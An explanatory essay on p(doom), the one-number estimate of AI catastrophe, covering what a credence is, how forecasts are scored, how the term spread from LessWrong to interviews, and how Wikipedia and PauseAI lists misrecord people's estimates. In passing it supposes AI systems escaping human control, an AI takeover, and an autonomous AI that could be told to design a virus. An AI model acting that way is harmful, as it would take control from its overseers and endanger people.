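# P(doom), the one-number estimate of AI catastrophe, and why confident predictions spread

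## What p(doom) states and what a stated probability is

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or an outcome about as bad. In probability theory P(A) stands for the probability of an event A, and here "doom" takes the place of the event. The expression started as shorthand on an internet forum and became a stock interview question after 2023. People usually answer it with one percentage. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). (Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend.)

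Hubinger's statement is unusually complete because it includes both an outcome (the death of every human) and a deadline. Many people who give a p(doom) specify neither, and they do not all have the same event in mind.

*What is "p(doom)"?*, from AISafety.info, defines the term as the likelihood of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. It adds that, although the word "doom" suggests fate, the number covers only whether the catastrophe happens, not whether it is inevitable. Philosophers disagree about what counts as an existential catastrophe. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses four broad approaches to defining it, and human extinction is only one of them. A well-known alternative, from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A future in which billions of people live on but never again have a say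 in anything important could count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, but not under the extinction definition.

People use "doom" to refer to three different outcomes. Extinction means that everyone dies. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control of their future, even if they survive. Catastrophe means very large harm, though the threshold differs between sources. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of the 21 people who answered the question on the definition did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is small and self-selected, but it suggests that many people who follow the subject use "doom" more narrowly than Ord's definition does.

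The cause varies too. Some speakers count only disasters in which an AI system escapes human control, while others include those caused by people who use AI to build biological weapons. The deadline also varies a great deal. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists death from AI within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, and shortly after the arrival of some future kind of AI, then mentions about ten other readings. King notes that one podcast host apparently means the chance that AI ever kills humanity. The term arose in conversation, and nobody was responsible for defining it.

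### Credence and measured frequency

A car insurer can work out an accident rate by counting. If it covered 100,000 drivers last year and 4,000 of them had an accident, the rate is 4%, and anyone with access to the files can check it. Statisticians call the 100,000 drivers the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes finite frequentism, the view that a probability is a proportion of this kind.

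Even the insurer has to use some judgment. A new customer may be 22, live in the country and drive an old van. Young drivers, rural drivers and van drivers have different accident rates, and the data don't determine which rate to use for this customer. Still, the insurer will cover another hundred thousand drivers next year, so it will find out from their claims if it has grouped its customers badly.

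Some events happen only once, so there is no series of outcomes to count. A coin tossed exactly once comes up heads either 0% or 100% of the time, even if it is fair. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 2020 US presidential election as an example of an unrepeatable event. Yet it seems sensible to have thought, the week before that election, that one candidate had a 60% or an 80% chance of winning.

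A probability of this sort is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. In the classic betting interpretation, your credence in an event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if the event happens. If that price is 20p, your credence is 20%. AISafety.info uses the example of a sports match, where someone who gives a team a 20% chance of winning might accept odds of 4 to 1 against it, even if the two sides have never met before.

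P(doom) is a credence, a person's degree of belief that doom will happen. Someone who gives a figure of 20% is not reporting how often doom has followed in similar cases, and need not have a formal model that produces the number. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no direct precedent from which to calculate a rate. One can instead count extinctions of other species or past causes of mass death, but AISafety.info advises readers to treat the resulting rates with some skepticism, and it is not obvious that the extinction of other species is relevant.

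Credences have to obey some rules. Suppose a person gives 10% to extinction and 10% to disempowerment without extinction, but only 15% to "one or the other". A bettor can buy from them a £1 bet on "one or the other" for 15p, and sell them a £1 bet on each outcome separately for 10p apiece. The person has taken in 15p and paid 20p. If either outcome occurs, they win £1 on one bet and lose £1 on another, and if neither occurs, no bet pays out, so they lose 5p whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and the usual lesson is that rational credences must follow the rules of probability.

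Requiring someone's probabilities to add up is a weak test, because a person with a p(doom) of 1% and a person with a p(doom) of 90% can both pass it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this requirement alone even permits complete certainty in nonsense. Much of the dispute over whether such credences should guide policy arises because the rules of probability can show that someone's numbers are inconsistent with each other, but not that they fit the world.

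### Conditional estimates

Many estimates of doom contain an "if", spoken or not. A conditional estimate is a probability that assumes something else happens first, and the notation marks the assumption with a vertical bar, which readers pronounce "given":

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

With a fair die, the chance of rolling a 1 is 1/6 and the chance of an odd number is 1/2, so the chance of a 1 given an odd number is 1/3. Estimates of AI doom are often conditional on superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If doom can come about only through superintelligence, p(doom) equals P(doom | superintelligence) multiplied by P(superintelligence). Someone who thinks that superintelligence has a 25% chance of arriving this century, and that doom is 40% likely if it does, has a p(doom) of 10% for the century. If asked for a number, this person could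 honestly give the 40% conditional estimate or the 10% overall estimate.

In a discussion of *Stop talking about p(doom)* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader wanted to split the term into the probability of getting artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches humans in all areas) and the probability of doom if we get it. Another complained that the usual number leaves out what people do about the risk. The probability might be much lower with effective global regulation than with none, but a single percentage makes the danger look fixed.

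### How to score a forecast

A track record can sometimes distinguish good credences from bad ones when the rules of probability cannot. The philosopher Frank Ramsey asked how strongly a person who tends to think yellow toadstools unwholesome should believe it of any particular one. He answered that the strength of the belief should generally match the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Forecasters now call this match calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if about seven in ten of the events they rate at 70% come true, about two in ten of those they rate at 20%, and so on.

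It takes many forecasts to check whether a person's stated probabilities are accurate. Someone who gave an event a 70% chance was not necessarily wrong if it didn't happen, since three in ten such events should not happen.

The Brier score puts a figure on each forecast. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

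Lower Brier scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so 0.25 is a useful benchmark for a forecaster who knows nothing.

A calibrated forecaster who rates ten events at 70% and sees seven of them happen gets seven Brier scores of 0.09 and three of 0.49. The average is 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If the forecaster had rated all ten at 95% to sound surer, the seven hits would have scored 0.0025 each and the three misses 0.9025 each. The average would have risen to about 0.27, worse than answering 50% throughout. In general, forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

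Scoring of this kind needs a clear event and a date. In the *Financial Times* in September 2026, the columnist Tim Harford credits the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock with a remedy for vague experts, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, then set a deadline and wait. Harford says waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is that all humans will die.

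Suppose three people give extinction by 2036 probabilities of 1%, 10% and 90%. If humanity is still here in 2036, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.81. If everyone has died, the 90% forecast has the best score, but nobody is left to calculate it. People can therefore score these forecasts only if humanity survives, in which case a forecast of 0% always scores best, whatever the evidence supported beforehand.

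Betting money does not solve this problem, because the end of the world would destroy the value of the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. One of the Effective Altruism Forum commenters was more suspicious, arguing that bold forecasters in sport or finance stand to lose money, while people who warn that others underestimate doom do not expect to be around if they are right. The commenter added that these people are asking for resources now.

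Survival up to the present is slight evidence for lower estimates. A 10% estimate of extinction over the past decade implied a 90% chance of survival, and a 1% estimate implied a 99% chance, so survival favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. It is stronger evidence against very high estimates with short deadlines, since a 90% estimate implied only a 10% chance of survival. If an estimate was conditional on superintelligence, survival without superintelligence does not test it, because the condition has not been met.

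### Uncertainty, precision and manner

People who hear a p(doom) often confuse three things. The first is how unsure the speaker is about the outcome. This uncertainty is greatest at a credence of 50% and almost disappears near 0% or 100%. A credence's closeness to 0% or 100% is called its extremity.

Precision is how exact the stated number is. "11.3%" is more precise than "about 10%", which is more precise than "between 5% and 50%". An estimate can be precise without being extreme, such as 48.6%, or extreme without being precise, such as "practically certain". A stated probability can also be more precise than the belief behind it. Someone with a vague opinion might pay up to 5p for the £1 bet on doom and refuse to sell it for less than 30p, with no settled view about any price in between, but still answer "10%" if an interviewer presses for one figure.

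A speaker's tone of voice, choice of words and hedging also convey confidence. Someone who answers "10%" is unsure of the outcome but may still sound exact and assured. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Hubinger's number was close to Hinton's, but his phrasing ("really do earnestly believe") was not hesitant. He was expressing a belief that AI *could* kill everyone, and his figure of somewhat above 10% leaves a large chance that it will not.

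Axios describes how a p(doom) can be misunderstood. Inside an AI laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. I think the two interpretations are compatible. Someone waiting for a biopsy result, for example, can be very unsure what it will show and still face a risk that nobody would choose to run.

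The confusion matters because listeners reward some of these qualities more than others. The certainty premium is the extra belief or attention that a claim gains when the speaker states it without doubt. An extreme estimate can have a similar effect. *Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015) summarises research by Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince, who found that people trust a forecaster more when she gives an event a higher likelihood. Their participants took the high number as a sign that she was more confident and had done a deeper analysis, though a high number shows neither. If the same holds for AI, a person who puts doom at 95% gains more trust from the number itself than a person who puts it at 10%, who has to gain trust some other way, such as by sounding sure.

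Higher confidence alone does not improve a Brier score. The forecaster who raised ten forecasts from 70% to 95% ended up with a worse score than someone who knew nothing. Bagchi and Ince's finding suggests that the audience would have trusted those forecasts more, at least until the results came in.

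## How a forum abbreviation became an interview question

The earliest known use of p(doom) dates from May 2009, when a programmer, Tim Tyler, was arguing with other readers of LessWrong, a forum for people who like to reason with explicit probabilities. Tyler thought humanity's position was rather good. People had predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and had always been wrong, and he wondered "why p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated". One explanation he offered was attention-seeking. "Doom sells," he wrote, pointing to the notice the astronomer Martin Rees received for giving a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*.

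Tyler didn't explain the abbreviation, and readers of that forum hardly needed him to. He wasn't writing about AI in particular. His other examples were Al Gore and the Doomsday Clock, so his "doom" seems to have meant the end of the world from any cause, and the link to AI came later. Someone may also have used the expression before him. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, citing the *New York Times*, credits a Boston programmer in 2009 but presents the claim as hearsay. It is equally cautious in saying that Eliezer Yudkowsky made the term popular. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

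People on the forum asked each other for such numbers with or without the abbreviation. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, answered a LessWrong questionnaire about AI risks with a range of roughly 5% to 50%. For the next decade the habit stayed mostly among LessWrong readers and AI researchers. Few outsiders expected AI to become powerful enough for the answer to matter, so they had little reason to ask.

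P(doom) reached a wider audience in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and in May Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began warning the public about AI. That same month, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a warning that compared the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By July the Australian broadcaster ABC was introducing p(doom) to general readers, under a headline that began "It started as a dark in-joke".

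In December the technology columnist Kevin Roose wrote in the *New York Times* that p(doom) was a common icebreaker in San Francisco and that strangers at two events that year had casually asked him for his. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud company Box, told him that it came up at almost every dinner. Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* repeats Roose's remarks and describes the term as a half-serious inside joke that had become mainstream. It also reports a p(doom) range for Emmett Shear, who had been interim chief executive of OpenAI for 72 hours the month before.

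In March 2024 Sean Thomas published a table in *The Spectator* of well-known people ranked by their p(doom) estimates. The same year, the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named their record label p(doom) Records. Most people still hadn't heard of the term, and Axios describes the online panic of September 2026 as the moment when millions discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds.

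### The exchange on air

By then the question had a standard form in interviews. The host asks for a p(doom), the guest gives a percentage, and the host reacts or offers their own. The percentage is then an obvious choice for the interview's title or a clip.

In June 2025, Lex Fridman, a computer scientist with a very popular interview show, asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, for his p(doom). Fridman apologised for raising a "ridiculous concept" and put his own at about 10%, but Pichai didn't give a number (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*).

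Pichai talked for a minute and a half without giving a number. He said the subject sometimes came up in kitchen conversations at work. He argued that it is very hard to organise all of humanity around one goal, but that if p(doom) were really high, everyone would at some point want to lower it, and people who work together on a problem can usually solve it. For this reason, he described the risk as partly "self-modulating". He said this made him optimistic, although he thought that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He also had a lot of faith in humanity to meet the moment. Fridman liked the answer and added that one should also ask about p(doom) without AI, since AI might save civilization from other threats.

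Pichai was distinguishing the danger before people respond to it from the danger that remains afterward. Only the remaining danger is a p(doom) in the usual sense, and he was hopeful about it. Yet Windows Central reported in its headline that Google's CEO considered the *probability* of existential doom "pretty high", though he was counting on humanity to rally. It quoted him, by way of Axios, as optimistic "but ... the underlying risk is actually pretty high", ending the quotation with the risk. In the transcript, the "but" comes after the risk and introduces his faith in humanity.

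The Argentine newspaper El Cronista ran a headline in which Google's CEO "confessed" that AI would destroy civilization, though its article mentioned that Fridman had supplied the 10% and that Pichai had named no figure. PPC Land (2025), a marketing news site, put Pichai's self-modulating argument in its headline, so it was possible to report a careful answer accurately. But some of the coverage still implied that Pichai had a high p(doom), even though he had declined to give a number.

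Liron Shapira has built his podcast, *Doom Debates*, around the question. The segment "What's Your P(Doom)" has a trademark sign after its name and a sung jingle that consists mostly of the question. Another regular segment, the "Doom Train", takes guests through reasons AI might spare us, for example to keep us as pets. Shapira usually asks for the number early. In *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives* he asked the computer scientist Moshe Vardi after seven minutes. In *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity* he asked both guests and, towards the end, his producer. His seven-year-old son gave his own number on a May 2026 livestream titled *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The “Off Switch" Debate*.

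A guest's revised estimate can be the subject of a whole episode. The economist and blogger Noah Smith returned to the show early in 2026, and Shapira introduced his new number as "breaking news" in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* He meant this partly as praise, because he thinks it rare and admirable for a prominent intellectual to change his mind about doom. Shapira reminded Smith that he had earlier put total extinction at 0.1%. Smith replied that civilizational collapse would have been "maybe" 1% back then. Shapira suggested that the new figure was roughly 10%, and Smith agreed.

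The "10x" in the title is correct only if Smith's earlier estimate was 1%, a figure he supplied in hindsight during the interview. He had actually given 0.1%, which would make the increase a hundredfold, but that estimate covered only extinction, while the new one covered extinction or collapse. Smith said his view of superintelligence had barely changed, but he had started to think about a different danger, an AI that is powerful and autonomous before it has stable goals of its own. He compared it to a genie that somebody could tell to design and release a virus, and asked listeners to imagine COVID with a 90% death rate and a longer period without symptoms.

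Smith also openly explained where the 10% came from. He asked several chatbots, whose estimates started at about 1.5%, and "badgered" them with further considerations until the estimates reached 10% and stopped rising. He then looked at a 2023 survey of AI experts, saw one cluster of answers around zero and another around 10%, and decided people should act as if the second group were right. This is more a reason for caution than an estimate of how likely the virus is. People who listen to the whole episode can judge his reasoning, but the title gives only the size of the jump.

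Shapira can also get a number from a guest who hasn't offered one. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told him that without a change of course "we're headed to the bad future". Shapira asked, "So we're talking 50% plus?" and Harris said, "More than 50%." The exchange takes up the first ten seconds of *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!*, well before the guests are introduced.

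Other shows have picked up the routine. In July 2026 Milk Road AI, an investing podcast that calls itself 99% optimistic about AI, invited Shapira on as a guest. The question came about three minutes in. Milk Road used Shapira's own estimate in the episode's title, a 50% chance that AI kills us by 2050, and Shapira republished the episode as *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air*.

### Why the answer is easy to pass on

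A percentage fits in a headline or a short clip, and Fast Company called p(doom) a "much more tweetable metric" for an argument that had been going on for years. People ask for *your* p(doom), and they learn something about you from the answer even if they learn little about AI. The answer is also hard to contradict because it describes your own belief. A critic can dispute Pichai's claim that humanity unites against obvious threats, but if Fridman says his p(doom) is 10%, that is presumably his estimate.

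All the answers appear to lie on one scale. Fast Company described P(doom) as running from zero to 100 and available to "AI experts and average know-nothings" alike, and spoke of a person's "score". An editor can therefore rank the scores, as Thomas did from Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, at the bottom to Yudkowsky at the top. An editor could not rank Pichai's argument this way. A guest's number can also change between interviews, which gives a show a reason to invite the guest back.

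People can answer the question with a number and no argument. A child or a laid-off film producer can therefore answer it as easily as a professor, but a well-considered answer looks the same in print as a guess.

### A number as a badge

Some critics think the main function of a p(doom) is social, because having a number marks the speaker as someone who has thought seriously about the risks of AI. People often cite Roose's column and Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* for this view. It fits the term's early use at gatherings of AI worriers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Guests would open a conversation with "What's your p(doom)?" or "What are your timelines?", meaning how soon they expected AI to pass certain milestones, and anyone who had to ask what either question meant was evidently new.

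The best support for this reading comes from Fast Company, which observed that most people active in AI had by then volunteered a number "even if they believe it's a stupid question". People who answer a question they think is stupid probably have some reason besides wanting to inform the listener. They may not want to seem ignorant or evasive, or as though they have never considered whether their work could kill people.

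Still, someone may enjoy belonging to the group that talks about p(doom) and also mean what they say. The badge theory explains why people have a number ready better than it explains which number they give, because people who use the term fluently give numbers from almost 0% to almost 100%. The size of the number may show which camp they belong to within the group, but Smith doesn't fit that idea well. He moved towards Shapira's camp on the number, yet in the same episode he told Shapira that he and Yudkowsky had achieved nothing in policy because they talked to Washington as if it were a LessWrong discussion.

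### What the question is good for

The question is useful with speakers who prefer to be vague. "Pretty high" could mean 5% to one listener and 60% to another, and a chief executive can say it without committing himself to much. Harris's "bad future" was similarly vague until Shapira pressed him and he said "more than 50%". Listeners then knew that he thought the bad outcome more likely than not if nothing changes, and could ask him to defend that. The question doesn't always get a figure, as Pichai showed, but the interviewer still learns something about the guest when it doesn't.

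The question can also quickly show where two people differ. If one person says 1% and another says 50%, they probably disagree about what AI will be able to do or how people will respond, and they can look for the point where their disagreement starts. If both say 10%, they might do better to discuss policy, provided they mean the same thing. Shapira defends his segment on similar grounds, since he finds that guests' policy views often follow from their numbers. The question was useful with Smith because explaining why his figure had changed made him say which kind of disaster he had been leaving out.

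Harford is more doubtful. He writes in his column that many forecasts have little to do with the future. Their most common use, he says, is small talk. Predicting that Arsenal will win the Champions League feels more intelligent than discussing the weather, and he compares such predictions to snack food, "addictive but hardly nutritious". Other people forecast to get attention, which is what Tyler suspected in 2009. Harford worries that AI draws attention away from other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

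Forecasts can also build a reputation, even if they often fail. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, tried to apply Newton's physics to the economy without much success, but he did well by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true. Harford's oldest example is the astrologer of Louis XI of France, who correctly predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week. The king was alarmed and decided to execute him, but first asked the astrologer to predict his own death. The astrologer aimed to survive rather than to be accurate, so he said he would die three days before the king, and the king spared him.

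These stories show that people make predictions for many reasons, but they don't show that people who state a p(doom) are insincere. Harford has a better objection, which applies even to an honest and accurate number. He retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a large maker of mainframe computers. Its planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power in the 1980s and 1990s, in millions of instructions per second. They may have got the total right, but they couldn't decide what to build from that alone, and they hadn't thought seriously about whether people would want the power in mainframes, which the company sold, or in laptops and game consoles.

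A p(doom) has the same limitation. Someone who knew for certain that the right figure was 10% still wouldn't know whether to spend money on screening orders for synthetic DNA, on preventing AI systems from escaping human control, or on a treaty to slow development. Smith's answer became useful for making that choice when he started talking about engineered viruses, which he could have done without giving the 10% figure.

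Harford says there are serious conversations to have about regulation, jobs, misinformation and how to stop AI from killing everyone, and asks whether the ritual exchange of numbers is "a good way to start those conversations, or a good way to avoid them". He leaves the question open. Judging by the interviews, it depends on how long people keep talking. Fridman and Pichai discussed the end of civilization for about three minutes, then moved on to Google's new video-calling system after the break. Smith and Shapira kept talking for another 40 minutes about rogue AI, how society might respond to a disaster and how to talk to policymakers.

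## What executives, pioneers and officials have said, and how the lists are made

Most of the p(doom) numbers that journalists repeat come from short spoken answers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave one on stage in September 2025, when Jim VandeHei, who runs Axios, asked for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei said, before giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports.

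Taken literally, the two figures leave no room for a merely decent future, so Amodei was probably dividing the possibilities into two broad groups rather than estimating the chance of one defined event. Axios explained p(doom) to its readers as the chance that AI "destroys humanity". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took his phrase to cover badly misused AI and threats to "societal systems" as well. Amodei's quoted answer doesn't settle which reading is right. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised its warning as civilization-level damage "absent smart, speedy intervention", a condition he had not attached to the 25%.

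The table sets his answer beside those of six other people.

| Speaker | Answer | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" | September 2025 | "really, really badly" | not stated | not stated |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Most likely it'll be good"; journalists give up to 20% | July 2025 (quotation) | not stated | not stated | not stated |
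| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Big enough to take seriously" | October 2025 | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "non-zero", but "nonsense to put a probability on it" (paraphrase) | February 2024 | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal | "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic" | July 2023 | "catastrophic" | not stated | not stated |
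| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | 2011 | human extinction | within a year of roughly human-level AI | "badly done AI" |
| Lina Khan, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission | about 15% (exact words not stated) | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |

Only Legg's answer has a deadline and a condition, and it is the oldest of the seven. He was answering the LessWrong questionnaire that Alexander Kruel, a contributor, emailed to AI experts in 2011, according to *Interview series on risks from AI*. Kruel asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI" and restated the question in conditional probability notation. Legg replied that it depended a lot on definitions. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually, with technology likely playing a part, but he saw a big difference between extinction within a year of something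 like human-level AI and extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, is the only one of the seven whose arithmetic is partly public. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the campaign site for a book by Yudkowsky, quotes him as saying that he had been asking people for weeks to convince him not to worry, and that "it hasn't happened yet". Australia's ABC reported two of the inputs to his 20%. He gave a 50% probability to AI reaching human-level capabilities within a decade, and a probability of more than 50% to AI systems, or humans using them, turning the technology against humanity at scale. If the second figure assumes the first event, the two together come to more than

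0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

That is already above 20%, so Bengio must have included something else that lowered the result, perhaps the chance that such an attack would fail. His estimate also depended on timing. If he became certain that human-level AI would arrive within the decade and changed nothing else, his 20% would become 40%.

People still quote his 20% estimate from 2023, but he has said more since. In October 2025 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that even a 1% chance of catastrophic events "like extinction or the destruction of democracies" was unacceptable, in the wording of Slashdot's summary. This concerns how much risk to tolerate and doesn't revise his estimate, but it suggests that he uses "catastrophic" for some outcomes that people would survive. Three months later he said that his latest research pointed to a technical solution for the biggest safety risks and that his optimism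 had risen "by a big margin", as Fortune (2026) reported.

Musk's number is hard to trace to his own words. Axios wrote in 2025 that he had put his p(doom) "as high as 20%", which makes 20% the top of his range. A year later, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) put it at "around 20%", which makes 20% his central estimate, but another Axios article that day still used "as high as". In July 2025, after his company released its Grok 4 model, Musk said that AI would most likely be good and that, if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Someone with a p(doom) of either 5% or 45% could say that.

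Altman and Hassabis gave no percentage. In September 2026 Altman told Axios that the industry was "sailing in unknown waters", and he hadn't given a number the year before either. Hassabis explained his refusal on *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* technology podcast. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* paraphrases him as arguing that if Hinton and LeCun disagree about the danger, nobody knows how large it is. He still thought the risk worth debating and researching carefully, and didn't want to wait until the eve of artificial general intelligence.

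### How Wikipedia and PauseAI compile their lists

Readers who look up somebody's p(doom) usually find it in the table in Wikipedia's article on the term or in the *List of p(doom) values* from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems. Other sites rely on both. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, for example, refers readers to them for "compiled references".

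In autumn 2026 Wikipedia's table listed 39 people alphabetically, each with a number, a short description and usually a date. Volunteers add entries from any source they can cite, including news articles, podcasts, YouTube videos and posts on X. The deep learning pioneers Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who won the Turing Award (the highest honour in computing), appear alongside the live streamer Destiny and the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. Some entries have footnotes that explain the number, but these include a deadline for only four of the 39 people.

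The entry for Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is "10–90%", but that range comes from a remark about other people's overconfidence, not an estimate of his own. In August 2022 he was writing about what would happen if somebody developed transformative AI very soon, in a world much like the present one. He said he didn't have "much sympathy" for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that situation below 10% or above 90%. His own estimate could have been 15% or 80%. Wikipedia quotes the remark in a footnote. PauseAI ranks Karnofsky among people whom Wikipedia lists at 50%, such as Emad Mostaque and Paul Christiano, which is where the midpoint of 10–90% would put him.

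Wikipedia's editors turned the verbal answers of Altman and Hassabis into ">0%". Almost everyone has a p(doom) above zero, including a person who puts the chance at one in a billion. "Big enough to take seriously" at least rules that person out, so the entry contains less information than the words it replaced, even though it looks more exact. (A footnote has the words.)

The dates are unreliable too. Legg's entry is dated 23 May 2025, which, according to the article's own references, is when an editor retrieved the 2011 questionnaire. A reader would reasonably conclude that Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave his range of 5% to 50% in 2025, but he gave it before modern chatbots existed. The entries for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and for Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also have retrieval dates, but Andreessen's is only a few months off and Mann's only a few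 days.

The entry for Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is dated 12 July 2023, as is the Fast Company article on p(doom) in the references. But that article repeats Roose's column from December 2023. Somebody probably wrote 7 December as 7/12, and somebody else read it as July 12 in the American format.

Amodei's entry reads "10–25%", with the date of the Axios event in September 2025 and a citation to the Axios article. He said 25% that day, and the article doesn't mention 10%. The range presumably comes from another occasion, and in this case the error makes him look less worried than he said he was.

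PauseAI's list is a ranking from the highest number to the lowest, with familiar dangers mixed in for comparison. Ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette come just below Yudkowsky, and a single pull comes between Amodei and Khan. With six chambers and a fresh spin each time, anyone can work these out:

one pull: 1/6 ≈ 17%

ten pulls: 1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 84%

Those figures follow from the design of the revolver, whereas Amodei's is a degree of belief. The time periods also differ. The shark attack figure near the bottom is a yearly risk and the BASE jumping figure assumes a jump every week for a year, while many of the people gave no period. PauseAI ranks the estimates despite telling readers that speakers often leave out the time horizon, which makes comparison "a bit difficult".

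The ranking also mixes individuals with survey averages, and it includes PauseAI's own founder, Joep Meindertsma. A note beside his name says the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'", so his 40% already allows for the chance that campaigns like his succeed. Pause IA, the movement's French branch, translated the list as *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, a ranking of "scientists", though it includes a blogger and Meindertsma. The French note says the remaining 60% "consider" something, which misrepresents part of one man's estimate as the majority opinion in a poll.

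Details also disappear between versions. PauseAI's list once had a note saying that the number given by Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, "specifically means AI takeover", but the note was gone by May 2026. The May 2026 version still listed Khan as head of the Federal Trade Commission and LeCun at Meta, although both had left. It ended with an invitation to join PauseAI. In 2024 the list began with the lowest number, so LeCun was at the top, but it now begins with the highest. This change in order alone makes the page more alarming to a person who reads only the first few rows.

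### Who gets onto a list

Sundar Pichai, who answered Lex Fridman's question at length but didn't give a number, isn't in Wikipedia's table. The table lists Fridman at 10% and cites that same conversation. It also lists specific percentages for Roose and Newton, who hosted *Hard Fork* when they interviewed Hassabis, but gives only ">0%" for Hassabis.

Refusing to give a number therefore usually removes a person from the record or leaves a nearly meaningless entry. Hassabis seems to dislike this kind of question in general. In July 2025 Fridman asked him for the probability of Google DeepMind "winning", and he replied that winning was "the wrong way to look at it", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. If cautious people avoid the question more often than confident ones do, the lists will overrepresent confident people.

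Attention also affects who is listed. Four of the 39 entries in Wikipedia's table cite Liron Shapira's show *Doom Debates*, so his choice of guests partly determines the table's contents. One of the four episodes has its guest's 85% estimate in the title. Other hosts may then ask the same person again, and each new interview gives editors another source to cite. The lists can also prompt the statements they collect. Wikipedia's source for Roman Yampolskiy's highest figure is a post in which he stated it and linked to PauseAI's page.

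The same thing happens when people search for opinions instead of compiling them by hand. *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask* describes a tool its author built to search 392 episodes of podcasts about AI and related subjects. A search for p(doom) "surfaces some striking contrasts", the author writes, and the first example is a guest whose estimate is 90–99%. The range in the title starts at 10%, although Wikipedia lists several people at 1% or less.

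A made-up example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose 80 out of 100 researchers have a p(doom) of 2% and the other 20 have a p(doom) of 50%. The average is 11.6% and the median is 2%. Now suppose interviewers find the worried researchers more interesting, so half of them end up on a list but only a tenth of the others do. The list has ten people at 50% and eight at 2%. Its average is about 29% and its median is 50%, even though every entry is accurate.

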